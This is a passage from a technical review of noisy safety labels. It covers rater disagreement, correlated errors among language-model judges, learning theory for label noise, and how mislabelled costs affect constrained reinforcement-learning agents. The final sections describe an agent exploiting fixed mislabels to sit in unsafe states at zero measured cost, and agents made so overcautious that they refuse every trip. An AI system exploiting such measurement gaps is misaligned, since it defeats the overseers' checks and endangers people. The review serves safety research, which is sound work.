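Two cut-offs on this scale separate "safe", "unsure" and "unsafe". The fuller versions also include combinations of traits, so that South Asian women, for example, can differ from what the separate effects of being South Asian and being a woman would predict. The analysis is Bayesian, which means it starts with broad assumptions about each effect and updates them with the ratings. It produces a range of plausible values for each effect and the probability that the effect is large enough to matter.

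With other characteristics held constant, race alone had no clear effect for the main groups, so the gap in the lynching example doesn't show that Black raters are stricter in general. Combinations of race and gender mattered more. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to avoid answering "safe", while East Asian women's odds of answering "unsafe" were about half those of White men. The effect of race also depended on how severe the conversation was. An Indigenous rater's estimated chance of answering "unsafe" rose from 20% for conversations that experts considered benign to 53% for those they considered extreme. For White raters, the difference was only 11 percentage points.

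Some of these estimates rest on very few people; only ten raters were Indigenous. The model estimates that Indigenous raters without a college education were 3.12 times as likely as White raters to report unsafe content, but the 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, so there may be no difference. The paper also contradicts itself about age, reporting in one place that older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings and in another that younger raters were more likely to answer "unsafe".

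Individual differences explain more than group membership does. A version of the model that used only which person had rated which conversation accounted for about 59% of the variation, and adding demographic characteristics and the round of data collection raised that to about 60%. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier research in which raters' individual habits or moral values predicted safety labels better than demographics did. Collecting such information is expensive, so demographics remain a useful substitute when a developer is recruiting raters whose habits are still unknown.

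### Harm in generated images

*Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar study with pictures. The researchers showed 630 people about 1,000 computer-generated images, each with the prompt that had produced it. The sample was balanced across 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age groups and five ethnicities. On average, 32 of these people and five safety policy experts rated each image.

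The 630 raters scored how harmful an image was to them and how harmful it would be to others, from 0 (completely safe) to 4 (completely unsafe). These are some of the average scores:

| Raters | Harm to me | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |
| Gen Z | 0.97 | 1.28 |
| Gen X | 0.96 | 1.27 |

The gaps shrink when people rate harm to others rather than to themselves. The difference between women and men falls from 0.23 to 0.09, and between Black and White raters from 0.43 to 0.20. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from asking people about harm to themselves, a question two people can answer differently and both be right.

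The group differences are statistically clear but modest. A randomly chosen woman has a 0.55 chance of giving a higher score than a randomly chosen man, where 0.5 would mean no difference. For a Black rater compared with a White rater, the chance is 0.57. Most disagreement must lie within these broad groups, since agreement was low everywhere, averaging 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some narrower groups were more cohesive. For instance, Black Gen Z raters agreed with one another noticeably more than with outsiders.

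Rastogi and colleagues report that 25% of images were judged safe by most experts but unsafe by the diverse raters. The gap was widest for images involving bias, while for violence the diverse raters were often more lenient. However, the experts were applying a policy, while the other raters were reporting harm as they saw it. The researchers also used the higher of each person's two harm scores, which makes an "unsafe" rating more likely. The result may therefore show that the policy overlooks stereotypes that many viewers notice, but it doesn't show that the experts mislabelled a quarter of the images by their own rules.

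Raters' comments explain some of their disagreements. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) analysed 5,372 comments by 637 people who rated images from the same kind of collection. One prompt asked for red paint over a sleeping man. Many raters called the picture violent because the paint looked like blood, but one pointed out that the prompt said paint. Clearer instructions could settle whether raters should judge the image alone or together with its prompt. Raters objected to another picture, of a secretary sitting on a table, both as sexual and as a stereotype of women's work. A clearer definition would help less there, because people disagree about whether such a stereotype is harmful.

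Wang and colleagues also found that distorted faces and poor image quality affected judgements of harm, although the safety categories didn't mention them. The comments don't represent all raters equally, because a third of the participants wrote none, and 90 people who wrote more than 20 each supplied over a third of the total.

### Do experts agree more?

Mental health is a hard test, because mistakes can be fatal and clinicians train for years. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to assess 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts and psychosis. The psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes, then used a common rubric to score every reply from 1 to 5 on eight scales, including empathy and the severity of potential harm. Reliability on the individual scales ranged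 from 0.087 to 0.295, where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.40 counts as poor.

The lowest figure was for boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply acknowledged the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a score of 2, and said in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the chatbot was an AI and not a professional. A colleague was satisfied if a reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The three raters also differed in what they prioritized overall. One looked first for direct harm, another asked whether a reply would encourage someone to seek help, and the third put the most weight on cultural context.

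Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects incompatible clinical philosophies that better measurement can't remove. The interviews support this more strongly than the scores do. The rubric evidently left room for two views about reminders, and adding a sentence to it could have made the psychiatrists' scores match even if they still disagreed about the rule. The reliability measure also falls when most replies deserve similar scores, and the strictest psychiatrist's averages on the two harm scales were both above 4.7 out of 5. Those averages are hard to interpret because the paper calls 5 the best score on every scale but later treats high harm scores as meaning more harm.

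The psychiatrists disagreed more when scoring replies about suicide than replies about attention deficit disorder. Their scores differed from their joint average by 0.598 points for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, and by 0.461 for replies that risked punishing behaviour linked to the disorder. Jafari and colleagues suggest that clinicians accept different levels of risk and differ on how directive a chatbot should be.

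More concrete questions seem to help. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians judge 90 simulated conversations with a 30-item form. Its items concern fairly specific behaviour, such as whether the chatbot asked a clear, direct question about suicidal thoughts. The form also settles the point that divided the psychiatrists by giving a chatbot that fails to mention that it is an AI a middle rating, "suboptimal" but with low potential for harm.

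Three clinicians rated each conversation on five dimensions of safety, and all three agreed on 336 of the 450 judgements. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.77. The comparable overall figure for the three psychiatrists was 0.147. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) also reports substantial agreement between human raters about replies to users with symptoms of psychosis, after clinicians helped write the criteria.

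The contrast suggests that unclear instructions cause much of the disagreement between experts, but it doesn't prove it, because the studies used different people, conversations and scales. Bentley and colleagues' clinicians also all worked for one company and received feedback between batches, so they may have shared standards that other clinicians would reject. Even among these clinicians, when two disagreed, the most common combination of ratings was "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

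For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), a larger group of psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies involving serious mental health situations. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. If half the replies had been desirable, raters would have agreed 50% of the time by chance, so 71–77% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.42 to 0.54. The test conversations were deliberately difficult, which probably lowered agreement. OpenAI acknowledges that professional opinions differ, but doesn't say how much of the disagreement came from slips or unclear criteria.

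### Inferring a rater's unwritten policy

Asking raters to explain every label is slow, and their explanations don't always match how they decided. Oesterling and colleagues therefore try to infer each rater's policy from the labels alone.

The researchers begin with a list of concepts that could matter for safety. For BeaverTails, a language model picked out relevant words and phrases, which the researchers condensed into 483 concepts such as "weaponry" and "drug acquisition". Software then marks which concepts occur in each text, about ten on average. A program fits a simple rule to one rater's labels, and the rule predicts "safe" unless certain concepts or combinations are present. The rule for the language model GPT-4o, for example, predicts "unsafe" for texts about explosives and for those that combine "substances" with "drug consumption methods".

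These rules correctly predicted between 71% and 91% of labels that the program had not seen. In another check, the researchers told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another. Each run's rule didn't rely on the topic GPT-4o had been told to treat as safe, as expected if the method works.

Oesterling and colleagues also had five language models label BeaverTails replies about drugs and weapons. Any two models disagreed on 10–20% of the replies. The models split almost evenly on replies about how to make a floor slippery, whether to drive to a mechanic with a stuck seat belt, and what drug smugglers earn. The prompt asked for "safe" or "unsafe" without defining either, so unclear instructions probably explain some of the disagreement. The researchers estimate that 3,000 to 6,000 BeaverTails labels could change if new people relabelled the data, but this is a guess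 because it applies a rate measured on models to human raters.

To study human raters, the researchers used 350 of the chatbot conversations that Homan and colleagues had studied. They fitted one rule to each person's labels and another to safety experts' labels, then looked for conditions that appeared only in the person's rule. Some people called a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even if the chatbot answered safely. These raters had misunderstood the task, because the instructions asked about the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The policy didn't clearly cover either situation, so the researchers attributed these disagreements to ambiguity.

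Researchers looked for differences in values by fitting rules to the majority label within each demographic group. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot later talked warmly about nature and asked about Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this conversation unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. College-educated raters, unlike those with less education, objected to a suggestion to drink tea for a cough, which could be taken as medical advice.

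The method finds patterns that would be hard to see in a table of labels, but it doesn't identify their causes. The researchers decide whether a pattern is a misunderstanding, an ambiguity or a difference in values, and they acknowledge that their rules show what people disagree about but not why. The Millennials may care more about correcting falsehoods, or they may have read the instructions differently. To find out, someone would have to clarify the instructions and ask both groups again. The data also include 123 raters per conversation instead of the 104 that Homan and colleagues kept, so some apparent misunderstandings may come from raters the earlier study excluded as unreliable.

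### When models agree with one another

Agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks when raters tend to make the same mistakes, which is a risk with the three models that Mo and colleagues used. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how often nine models erred together on 1,000 items from a text classification task. All nine were wrong on 51 items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

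effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

where k is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation. Nine models were therefore worth little more than two independent ones. Many of the shared errors went in the same direction, with models answering "contradiction" when the reference label said something else. A few of the 51 may be cases where the reference label was wrong and the models were right, and counting votes can't distinguish the two.

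*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of automatic judge made many of the same errors, and that more capable versions did too. Models may share errors because they learned from similar text. The paper suggests that the judges may also all read instructions too literally or miss conventions that human raters take for granted, but it could not separate these causes.

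Shared errors matter most when one model grades another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that a model acting as judge tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers it would also have given. By the same logic, a model that misses a dangerous interaction between two drugs will pass a reply that recommends both.

In Bentley and colleagues' study, four language models used the clinicians' form and agreed with one another about as well as the clinicians did, with an alpha of 0.78. Each model also gave nearly the same answers when it rated the conversations five times, with alphas between 0.92 and 0.98, so repeating the ratings would have revealed few errors. Yet the models missed between 15% and 23% of the behaviour that had high potential for harm according to the clinicians' consensus. A majority vote among the models would correct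 these false-safe labels only where most of the models had recognised the high potential for harm. Statistical methods that estimate each rater's error rate from patterns of agreement have the same weakness if they assume that raters err independently.

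## What can be learned from noisy labels when unsafe states are rare?

Random labelling errors don't favour any particular wrong rule, so a program with enough labels can often find a nearly correct rule even when a large share of them are wrong. This works much less well when unsafe states are rare, and it can fail completely when the errors are concentrated in particular kinds of case.

### Random errors

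Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, imagine a customs official who wants a rule for spotting smugglers. The official searches some travellers, but each search gives the wrong result with probability e, whoever the traveller is. The official has a finite list of possible rules, one of which is exactly right.

If searches never failed, the official could discard any rule that conflicted with a single search. When searches can fail, doing this would soon discard the right rule too. Angluin and Laird show that the official can instead pick the rule that conflicts with the fewest searches, as long as e is below one half.

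A rule conflicts with a label when the rule is wrong and the label is right, or the other way round. If the rule is wrong in a share d of all cases, then

share of labels in conflict = d(1 − e) + (1 − d)e = e + d(1 − 2e)

The right rule has a d of 0, so it conflicts with a share e of the labels. Every other rule conflicts with more. On the hospital floor, the rule "every cell is safe" is wrong for 5% of cells. If 10% of labels are wrong, the right rule conflicts with 10% of them and the all-safe rule with 14%. If 40% are wrong, the right rule conflicts with 40% and the all-safe rule with 41%. The gap shrinks from 4 percentage points to 1, so it takes roughly 16 times as many labels to tell the two rules apart.

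The official doesn't need to know e in advance, because the lowest rate at which any rule conflicts with the labels is an estimate of e. But finding the rule with the fewest conflicts can be very hard computationally, even for simple kinds of rule.

The errors have to be random. Angluin and Laird cite a result by Kearns and Li about malicious errors, which an adversary chooses. For a wide range of problems, no program can guarantee an error rate of ε if the share of malicious errors is ε or more. If 0.1% of cases are unsafe, a rule that calls every case safe is wrong in only 0.1% of cases. To guarantee a better rule, the program can tolerate less than one malicious example in a thousand.

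### Correcting for two flip rates

Safety labels are usually wrong at different rates for safe and unsafe cases. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) deals with this by changing the loss, the measure of each prediction's error that training minimizes.

Suppose a classifier makes a prediction about some state. Let U be the loss this prediction deserves if the state is truly unsafe, and S the loss it deserves if the state is truly safe. The training program sees only the label. It therefore needs two substitutes, U′ for an "unsafe" label and S′ for a "safe" label, that give the right loss on average. An unsafe state gets an "unsafe" label with probability 1 − β, and a safe state gets one with probability α, so the substitutes must satisfy

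(1 − β)U′ + βS′ = U

αU′ + (1 − α)S′ = S

Solving these two equations gives the corrected losses:

U′ = [(1 − α)U − βS] / (1 − α − β)

S′ = [(1 − β)S − αU] / (1 − α − β)

Statisticians call such a correction unbiased because the corrected loss, averaged over the random labels, equals the true loss. If α = 1%, β = 10%, and the true loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, then the corrected loss for predicting "safe" is 1.1124 when the label is "unsafe" and −0.0112 when the label is "safe". This averages 1 for a truly unsafe state and 0 for a truly safe one, as it would with perfect labels.

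But the corrected loss varies more from label to label. U′ and S′ differ by (U − S)/(1 − α − β), so for an unsafe state the variance that comes from the label is

β(1 − β)(U − S)² / (1 − α − β)²

For a safe state, α(1 − α) replaces β(1 − β). With both flip rates at 10% and U − S equal to 1, the variance is 0.14. With both at 45%, it is 24.75, so the program needs about 176 times as many labels to average out the errors equally well. When α + β equals 1, safe and unsafe states are equally likely to get an "unsafe" label, so the labels contain no information. The formula then divides by zero.

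In a test on artificial data, Natarajan and colleagues' methods were still over 88% accurate when 40% of the labels were wrong. Their theory assumes that the developer knows the noise rates α and β.

### Cautious thresholds

Let p be the probability that a state with certain visible features is truly unsafe. The state gets an "unsafe" label either because it is unsafe and the labeller notices, or because it is safe and the labeller raises a false alarm. The probability q of an "unsafe" label is therefore

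q = (1 − β)p + α(1 − p) = α + (1 − α − β)p

With α = 1% and β = 10%, this gives:

| True probability of danger (p) | Probability of an "unsafe" label (q) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 0.5% | 1.445% |
| 50% | 45.5% |
| 100% | 90% |

More dangerous states still get "unsafe" labels more often, so the noise doesn't change how states rank by danger. But a classifier trained on these labels learns q, the probability that a state is labelled unsafe, rather than p, the probability that it is unsafe. If the classifier is well calibrated to the labels, then among the states it scores at 20%, labellers marked 20% as unsafe.

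This makes little difference if the classifier only has to guess whether a state is more likely safe or unsafe. If the designers move the threshold from 50% to 45.5%, the classifier makes the same decisions as one trained on perfect labels.

It matters much more for a cautious filter. Suppose the hospital wants to block any state with more than a 0.5% chance of being unsafe, so it sets the classifier's threshold at 0.5%. Even a perfectly safe state scores 1%, so the filter blocks every state and the robot can't move. The correct threshold is 1.445%.

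The designers need a good estimate of α to find that threshold. If they estimate α at 2%, they will set the threshold at 2.44%, and the filter will let through states with up to a 1.6% chance of being unsafe, three times the intended limit. If they estimate α at 0.5%, they will set the threshold at about 0.95%, and the filter will again block everything.

### A thousand hazards in a million states

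Rare hazards also make most "unsafe" labels wrong. Suppose a system has one million states, 0.1% of them are unsafe, and the flip rates are again 1% and 10%:

| | Labelled safe | Labelled unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly safe | 989,010 | 9,990 | 999,000 |
| Truly unsafe | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Total | 989,110 | 10,890 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 "unsafe" labels, or about 8%, are right. For half of them to be right, α would have to fall to about 0.09%. The other 100 hazards are labeled "safe", and someone rechecking "safe" labels at random would find about one hazard in every 9,900 labels.

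A developer who knows the flip rates can estimate the number of hazards. If no states were dangerous, false alarms would produce about α × 1,000,000 = 10,000 "unsafe" labels, and each hazard raises the expected count by 0.89. The estimate is therefore (10,890 − 10,000)/0.89 = 1,000, with a standard error of about 112. The estimate doesn't identify which states are hazards, and a small error in α changes it greatly. Using an α of 0.9% instead of 1% raises it to 2,121, and using 1.1% makes it negative.

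### Errors that cluster on hard cases

The errors discussed so far have been class-conditional, but real errors are often instance-dependent, like the one that a shadow caused on the hospital map. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes how a statistical test on Clothing1M, a widely used set of clothing images, rejected the hypothesis that its label errors are unrelated to the image.

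*Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) compares class-conditional and instance-dependent noise by corrupting the same data ten times with each. The class-conditional errors were spread over all the cases in a class, while the instance-dependent errors repeatedly fell on the same cases. When errors depend on the instance, asking for another label for the same case may therefore repeat the mistake.

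Angluin and Laird give a small example in which such errors lead to the wrong rule. In hospital terms, suppose all the labelled examples come from two kinds of place, both unsafe. Dim stairs make up 10% of the examples, and labellers wrongly call them safe 60% of the time. Wet floors make up the other 90%, and labellers wrongly call them safe 48% of the time. The true rule, "both are unsafe", conflicts with 49.2% of the labels. The rule "only wet floors are unsafe" conflicts with 47.2%, so the program chooses it, even though fewer than half of all labels are wrong. Collecting more labels makes the program more likely to choose this wrong rule.

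Noisy labels also make cautious thresholds harder to set. Menon and colleagues consider noise that is equally likely to flip a safe or an unsafe label in any one state, but whose rate varies between states. A threshold of 50% then remains correct, but any other threshold t has to become t + f(1 − 2t), where f is the flip rate in that state. If the hospital's limit is a 0.5% chance of danger, the threshold should be about 1.5% in a bright corridor with a flip rate of 1% and 20.3% in a dim one with a flip rate of 20%, so no single threshold is right for both.

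Noisy labels can even rank cells in the wrong order of danger. A harmless cell in the dim corridor gets an "unsafe" label 20% of the time, while a cell in the bright corridor with a real 10% chance of danger gets one only 10.8% of the time. Menon and colleagues prove that the ranking stays correct for a class of noise that is worst where the true answer is most uncertain, but errors caused by bad lighting may not follow that pattern.

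Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, prove that collecting more data with noisy labels cannot repair some of this damage. They consider three kinds of state: one certainly unsafe, one certainly safe and one uncertain. In one scenario, the uncertain kind is unsafe 62.5% of the time, and labellers miss a fifth of the unsafe cases. In another, it is unsafe 37.5% of the time, and labellers raise false alarms on a fifth of the safe cases. In both scenarios, exactly half of the labels for the uncertain kind are "unsafe", so no amount of this data can distinguish the two, even though the best guess is "unsafe" in the first and "safe" in the second.

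If the two flip rates can add up to as much as ρ in any state, then on some problems every method has an error rate at least ρ/16 higher than the best classifier's. In this example ρ can be 0.4, which makes the minimum gap 2.5 percentage points. That loss of accuracy is small for many purposes, but it is 25 times the base rate in the million-state example.

### Can the labels show how often they are wrong?

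Developers rarely know the flip rates, and they often can't work them out from the labels alone. *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2022) describes a case that gets a particular label 70% of the time. If that label is "unsafe", the state may be certain to be unsafe, and labellers miss the danger 30% of the time. Or the state may have a 70% chance of being unsafe, and labellers miss 10% of unsafe cases and raise false alarms on 23% of safe ones. With only one label per case, developers can't tell which explanation is correct.

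The same problem affects the million states, even with class-conditional noise. Suppose the classifier finds 999,000 states that look alike, 1% of them labelled "unsafe", and 1,000 states of another kind, 90% of them labelled "unsafe". There may be 1,000 hazards and many labelling errors, as in the table, or every label may be right, in which case there are 10,890 hazards, most of them scattered among states that look harmless.

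Knowing the base rate would rule out the second explanation but leave some uncertainty. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (Bakshi and Maity, 2023) proves that even with a known base rate, the labels determine the best classifier only if there are exactly two classes and they are equally common. In the million-state example, a known base rate of 0.1% would put α between 0.99% and 1%, but β could still be anywhere from 0 to 10%.

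One way to estimate the flip rates α and β is to use states whose true class is certain, which researchers call anchor points. The share of definitely safe states labelled "unsafe" gives α, and the share of definitely unsafe states labelled "safe" gives β. This works only if the flip rate is the same for every state in a class. In Im and Grigas's example, two of the three kinds of state are certain, but the labellers' error rates on those two can't be used to infer their error rate on the third.

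Older methods find the single most certain case and estimate the probability of each label there, which is unreliable because one bad estimate can make the result inaccurate. In *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) use a group of cases instead. For each label, their method selects a group of at least a certain size in which that label is as common as possible, then counts the labels in the group. They prove the first limits on the error of such estimates for a finite amount of data, again assuming class-conditional noise.

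The error combines chance error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of selected states, and a bias that remains if some of those states belong to the wrong class. Suppose the method selects all 1,000 hazards and nothing else. At 95% confidence, the guarantee then allows an error of about 8.6 percentage points in β, whose true value is only 10%. The usual error would be nearer one point, since guarantees of this kind are conservative. But if a tenth of the selected states were actually safe, the estimate of β would be about 19%, however many labels there were. Selecting more states reduces the chance error, but when hazards are rare it soon adds many safe states, which increases the bias.

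Collecting several labels for each case is another approach, and it can handle instance-dependent noise. Liu and colleagues prove that three independent labels are enough to determine the flip rates for a given case, and that two are not. As in the audit of eleven safety datasets, three labels give enough equations to solve for three unknowns, which here are the state's chance of being unsafe and its two flip rates.

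In Liu and colleagues' example, three labellers would all answer "unsafe" 34% of the time under the first explanation and 51% under the second. But a developer would need many similar cases to estimate these percentages. The labels must also be independent given the truth about the case, and they aren't when labellers tend to make the same mistakes, as the nine language models did.

### When only some hazards are marked

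Often, only unsafe states are labelled. For example, a hospital keeps reports of where robots have had accidents, but no list of places where accidents can't happen. Learning from such data is called positive-unlabelled learning, and the "positives" here are the known hazards. Treating every unlabelled state as safe would give an α of 0 and a large β, because many hazards haven't been reported yet.

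The simplest assumption is that the marked hazards are a random sample of all hazards. As *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) explains, a state's chance of being marked is then proportional to its chance of being unsafe. If the hospital has reports for half of its hazards, a state with a 40% chance of being unsafe has a 20% chance of being marked.

*Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2026) restates a theorem from 2002 that applies under this assumption. The program should choose a rule that covers every known hazard and as few unmarked states as possible. Such a rule won't miss many other hazards, because the known ones are typical, and it won't block too much, because it covers few unmarked states. With enough known hazards and unmarked states to learn from, the rule will be nearly right, provided that one of the available rules is perfect.

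Accident reports are unlikely to be a random sample of unsafe states. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, point out that the marked cases may be the ones that are easier to obtain or more obviously positive (here, unsafe). A hospital will have many reports of robots on stairs and perhaps none of a robot that blocked a fire exit on a quiet night.

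Mansouri and Ben-David (2025), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, work out how much data a program needs under weaker assumptions. A program can still learn when some kinds of hazard are less likely to be marked than others, but it needs more marked hazards as those kinds become more under-represented. If the marked cases come from a different environment, such as another hospital, the data needed can grow exponentially with the number of features that describe a state, even when both environments define danger in the same way.

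They also drop the assumption that one of the rules is perfect. Without knowing the base rate, a program can then guarantee only that its error rate will be close to a certain multiple of the best rule's error rate. For a base rate π below one half, the multiple is

(1 − π) / π

Mansouri and Ben-David prove that no method can, in general, guarantee a smaller multiple of the best rule's error. If hazards and safe states are equally common, the multiple is 1, so the guarantee matches the best rule. If only 0.1% of states are hazards, the multiple is 999. If the best rule then makes 100 mistakes in a million states, the guarantee allows 99,900, while a rule that calls everything safe makes only 1,000. A rule that covers more unmarked states may be catching more hazards or blocking more safe states, and a program can't compute which effect matters more without the base rate. Even an approximate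 base rate improves the guarantee.

### Average accuracy and outright bans

Most of these theorems concern average accuracy, the share of all cases that a rule classifies correctly. But a ban on unsafe states needs a rule that identifies every unsafe state the system might reach.

In their customs example, Angluin and Laird confuse the error rate over all travellers with the share of smugglers missed. They suggest that an official who needs to identify smugglers at least 80% of the time should accept an error rate of 20%, but their error rate counts all travellers. If one traveller in a hundred is a smuggler, an official who never stops anyone catches no smugglers but has an error rate of only 1%, well within the 20% limit.

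Similarly, a rule guaranteed to be 99.9% accurate over the million states could still miss all 1,000 hazards. To be sure of missing none, the developer would need an error rate below one in a million. Even with perfect labels, Angluin and Laird's formula for a finite list of rules requires (1/ε) ln(N/δ) examples, where ε is the acceptable error rate, N is the number of rules and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. With an ε of one in a million, 1,000 rules and a δ of 5%, that is nearly ten million examples, or about ten for every state.

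Developers can instead weight a missed hazard more heavily than a false alarm. Natarajan and colleagues' correction works for any bounded loss, including one with unequal weights. But weighting a missed hazard 199 times as heavily is the same as blocking every state with more than a 0.5% chance of danger, so the result depends on α just as a cautious threshold does.

The result in *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) looks more encouraging. They find that, under instance-dependent noise, training as if all the labels were right is close to the best possible strategy unless the developer knows more about the errors. Some error is permanent, and its size depends on the share of cases where noise makes the wrong label more common than the right one or leaves the right one with only a weak majority. If that share is 0.1% of states, the permanent loss of accuracy is at most 0.1%.

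That 0.1% could include every hazard. Suppose the 1,000 unsafe states are all glass doors, and labellers miss them more often than not. A classifier that learns these labels perfectly will classify every glass door as safe and still be 99.9% accurate. Average accuracy also depends on how often each state appears in the training data, but a robot that pursues reward chooses where to go, and its shortest route may lead through the glass doors.

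## How does a wrong label change what a constrained agent does?

If labellers miss 1% of unsafe states, a constrained agent may behave almost as its designers intended, or it may spend all its time in unsafe states. The outcome depends on whether the errors vary from one visit to the next or always affect the same states, and on whether the agent gains by visiting them.

### Random errors and an average limit

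Suppose a limit on average cost allows at most a share d of the agent's steps to be unsafe, and let J be the true share. Each step gets a new label, with flip rates α and β. The share of steps labelled unsafe then follows the earlier formula for the probability of an "unsafe" label, with J in place of p:

measured share = α + (1 − α − β)J

The training program can enforce the limit only on the measured share. As long as α + β is below 1, keeping that share at or below d allows any policy with

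J ≤ (d − α) / (1 − α − β)

If d is 1%, α is 0 and β is 30%, J can reach 0.01/0.7, or about 1.43%. In 1,000 steps, the agent can take about 14 unsafe steps instead of 10. This effect is mild given that the labels miss nearly a third of unsafe steps. Even a β of 50% would only double the permitted share.

False alarms make the limit stricter. It takes far fewer of them to matter, because almost all steps are safe:

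| α | β | True share of unsafe steps that a 1% limit permits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1.43% |
| 0.3% | 30% | 1.00% |
| 0.5% | 30% | 0.72% |
| 0.9% | 30% | 0.14% |
| 2% | 30% | No policy meets the limit |

With an α of 0.3%, the false alarms offset the missed hazards, and the agent behaves as if the labels were perfect. An agent that uses its whole allowance has a measured share of 1% in each of the first four rows, so the designers can't tell from the measured share which of those rows applies.

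### A limit that no policy can meet

When α is 2%, an agent that never does anything unsafe still has a measured share of 2%, twice the 1% limit. The training program therefore raises λ, the weight on cost. With a step size η of 0.5, λ rises by at least 0.5 × (0.02 − 0.01) = 0.005 each round, so it is at least 50 after 10,000 rounds.

At first, the rising penalty makes the agent avoid real hazards, including the few that a 1% limit should have allowed. Once it has avoided them all, it cannot lower the measured share any further. The agent has given up reward that its designers meant it to keep, and the measured share is still above the limit.

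Limits on the total cost of a trip can fail in a worse way, because false alarms add up with every step. Suppose the hospital robot's shortcut takes 20 steps, one on a stair cell, and the detour takes 100, all safe. With an α of 2% and a β of 0, the average measured cost is 1 + 19 × 0.02 = 1.38 for the shortcut and 2 for the detour. The shortcut also earns more points, so the robot prefers it at every value of λ. If the robot can refuse trips, it refuses them all once λ passes about 7.

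An experiment in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) looks like a case of an unreachable limit. A simulated robot had to reach targets without touching obstacles, while keeping its average cost per run to at most 20 units. One method tested used the cost model from Chirra and colleagues. By the end of training, the model's estimate of the robot's average cost was 89.5, but the true average was only 8.2. The robot earned 5.8 points, compared with 23.5 for a robot trained on the true costs.

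Every label in this experiment was correct, because the researchers computed them from the true costs. The errors arose when the model turned a label for a whole run into costs for single steps. Chirra and colleagues prove that their cost function marks a safe state as unsafe if it appears more often in stretches labelled unsafe than in those labelled safe. A harmless patch of floor on the way to an obstacle can easily meet that condition.

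The method that Li and colleagues found overcautious was a rival to their own, but another team also found it overcautious on most tasks. In *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025), a simulated four-legged robot trained with this method had an average cost of 5.8, against a limit of 25, and earned a third less reward than a robot trained on the true costs. On one of the driving tasks, however, the method went over the limit, with an average cost of 33.8.

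### Errors that change and errors that stay

The formula for J assumes a new label at every visit. This roughly fits a person who watches the robot live and sometimes looks away, or a sensor that flickers. If the robot crosses a stair cell 1,000 times and 30% of the labels are wrong, about 700 crossings still count as unsafe.

An agent can learn whether a state is unsafe by averaging the feedback from many visits. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) describes an algorithm that treats every action as safe at first and estimates how unsafe each state is from the feedback so far. As the estimates improve, the agent learns to avoid the unsafe states, but it has to enter them to learn that they are unsafe.

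Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, applied the correction for flip rates that Natarajan and colleagues developed for classifiers to rewards. They prove that Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state, still converges to the best policy when it uses the corrected rewards. The agent needs more experience, by a factor of up to

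1 / (1 − e₁ − e₂)²

where e₁ and e₂ are the two flip rates. The factor is about 1.6 if both rates are 10%, and 6.25 if both are 30%. To estimate unknown flip rates, Wang and colleagues compare repeated observations of the same action in the same state. That works only if the errors change between visits.

If a technician labels a map only once, the errors in its labels don't change. A stair cell wrongly labeled safe has the same label on the agent's thousandth visit as on its first, so averaging over visits doesn't remove the error. A cost model's errors are also fixed once training ends. The raters' mistakes may have been random, but the trained network gives the same state the same score every time, at least until someone retrains it.

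The formula for J still holds with fixed errors, provided that α and β are measured over the steps the agent takes, not over all states. Suppose ten of 1,000 unsafe states have false-safe labels, so β is 1% across the states. If the agent takes all its unsafe steps in those ten, β is 100% across its steps. With an α of 0, the measured share is 0 whatever J is. The agent can stay in one mislabelled state for the whole run, with a measured cost of 0 and a true cost of 1 at every step.

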